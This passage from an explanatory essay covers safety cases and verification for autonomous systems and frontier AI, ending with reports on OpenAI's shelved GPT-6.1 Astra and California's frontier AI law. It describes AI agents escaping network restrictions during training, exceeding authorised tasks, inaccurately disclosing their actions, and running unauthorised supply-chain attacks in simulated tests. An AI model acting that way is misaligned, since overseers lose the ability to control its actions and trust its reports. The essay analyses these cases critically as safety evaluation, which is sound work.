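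For cars, Fisher and colleagues thought existing techniques and regulations were good enough for the reactions and rules layers, but not for the principles layer. Farrell and colleagues name ISO 26262, on the safety of vehicle electronics, and IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, as initial guidance, but judge existing standards a poor fit for systems that learn, adapt and work in open surroundings.

The difficulty of demonstrating safety limits the use of AI in the nuclear industry. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection robot whose designers put a safety system alongside the control system, with physical separation and redundancy between them. An assurance case can then rely mainly on the safety system, which can be much simpler than the controller it monitors.

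According to Fisher and colleagues, standards that rely on a list of hazards often assume that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the list will not change during the system's lifetime. An autonomous home robot that learns new behaviour could violate all three assumptions.

### Joining the evidence

The IEEE working group excluded certification and the collection of evidence from the scope of *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, but several gaps it identified would weaken any assurance case. One is the lack of methods for choosing and verifying a fallback. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have become weaker than required, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier from now on, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

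Another gap concerns the conditions under which a system should work. Car makers call these conditions the operational design domain, which may include the weather, the time of day and the type of road. The group wants similar definitions for places such as people's homes, which vary less predictably. It also wants methods for telling whether a system has left these conditions or its model of them was wrong from the start. In the aircraft example, flying at night would take the system outside its conditions, while the missing gliders would be an error in its model.

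Farrell and colleagues report that nobody has yet worked out how to combine proofs, simulations, tests and physical experiments into one convincing case. Some projects have made progress on a small scale. In one, a robot helps a person assemble a table and may hand over a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. The researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used results from one method to improve the models and requirements for another. This gives stronger support than three separate reports, because a disagreement between the methods can reveal a wrong assumption.

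How far simulation can replace physical tests is still uncertain. Luckcuck cites a study in which 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test also appeared in a crude simulation. That is encouraging, though the researchers already knew which bugs to look for. But when engineers checked 20 requirements for a robotic arm for capturing space debris, some that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

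Farrell and colleagues expect standard templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty years, and broad acceptance by regulators only after more than twenty years. Developers of language-model agents are going ahead without waiting for these. The dates come from a research roadmap that came out of a 2024 workshop with 30 participants, so they are rough goals rather than forecasts.

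### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply safety cases to the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. They define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) or deploy.

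Including training matters because an agent can do harm before its release. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was designed to work offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. A safety case that relied on this monitor would therefore need evidence of how quickly people respond as well as how quickly the monitor detects a problem.

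A safety case for a language-model agent also lacks an equivalent of the third claim in the aircraft's case. Run-time monitors and audits for hidden objectives only partly make up for this, so the case relies mostly on tests of behaviour.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Such tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could continue without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used external tools even when this could be unsafe. The model had meanwhile become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early.

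Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. It resembles the tension between safety and liveness properties. The user wants

□(act ⇒ authorised) and ◊finished

and an agent that pushes through every obstacle to satisfy the second may violate the first. An agent that stops at every obstacle has the opposite fault.

A failed test can be as conclusive as a counterexample from a model checker, because a single case of the model exceeding its authority disproves the claim that it never does. A clean result would have been much weaker evidence. A thousand tests without a violation would put the violation rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and only if the model behaved in the tests as it does in use. The evidence therefore supported a decision against release more strongly than a clean result would have supported a decision in favour.

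OpenAI's testing also differs from a proof in how it identifies violations. AJPF checks whether the agent believes it has permission to taxi. Whether a user who asked for a bug fix also authorised a change to the company's database depends on how one reads the request, so a person or another program has to judge each case. A counterexample from AJPF also shows which plan led to the error, whereas OpenAI still has to investigate why the new model became worse. If OpenAI corrects the model by further training, it will have to repeat the tests.

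These press accounts all draw on the same Wall Street Journal report. They give neither the failure rates nor the threshold the model missed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model fell slightly or far short, or whether the threshold was sensible.

### Who should judge

In this case the developer was the judge. Developers have the fullest access to their models and can act at once, but they lose money by delaying a release. Large developers try to manage this conflict of interest with internal review. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. Google DeepMind had several councils to approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time, which it has since rewritten, called for an "affirmative case" that the company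 had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's decision shows that internal review can stop a product, but it provides little evidence about the models that passed, because outsiders see mainly the results OpenAI chooses to publish.

An outside tester can supply some of the missing evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

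AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour. The results therefore support a claim about the model rather than about the product customers use. For the product, OpenAI would also need to show, with separate evidence, that the safeguards prevent such actions. AISI can publish its findings, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

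A regulator can decide that the evidence is not enough. An aviation authority, for example, may refuse a certificate, and the developer then has to produce better evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the regulator needs standards for judging the evidence and enough expertise to find its weakest part. Fisher and colleagues point out that an agent may operate in several countries whose requirements contradict each other.

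### What one current law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves most of the judging to developers. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

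In May OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices align with this act and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

The act does not require a proof, a minimum test score or approval from an independent body before release. An outsider can check whether a developer has published its framework, and the state can penalise false statements about catastrophic risk, but neither verifies an agent's decisions. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act would not have required OpenAI to test whether GPT-6.1 Astra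 asks for permission in everyday work.
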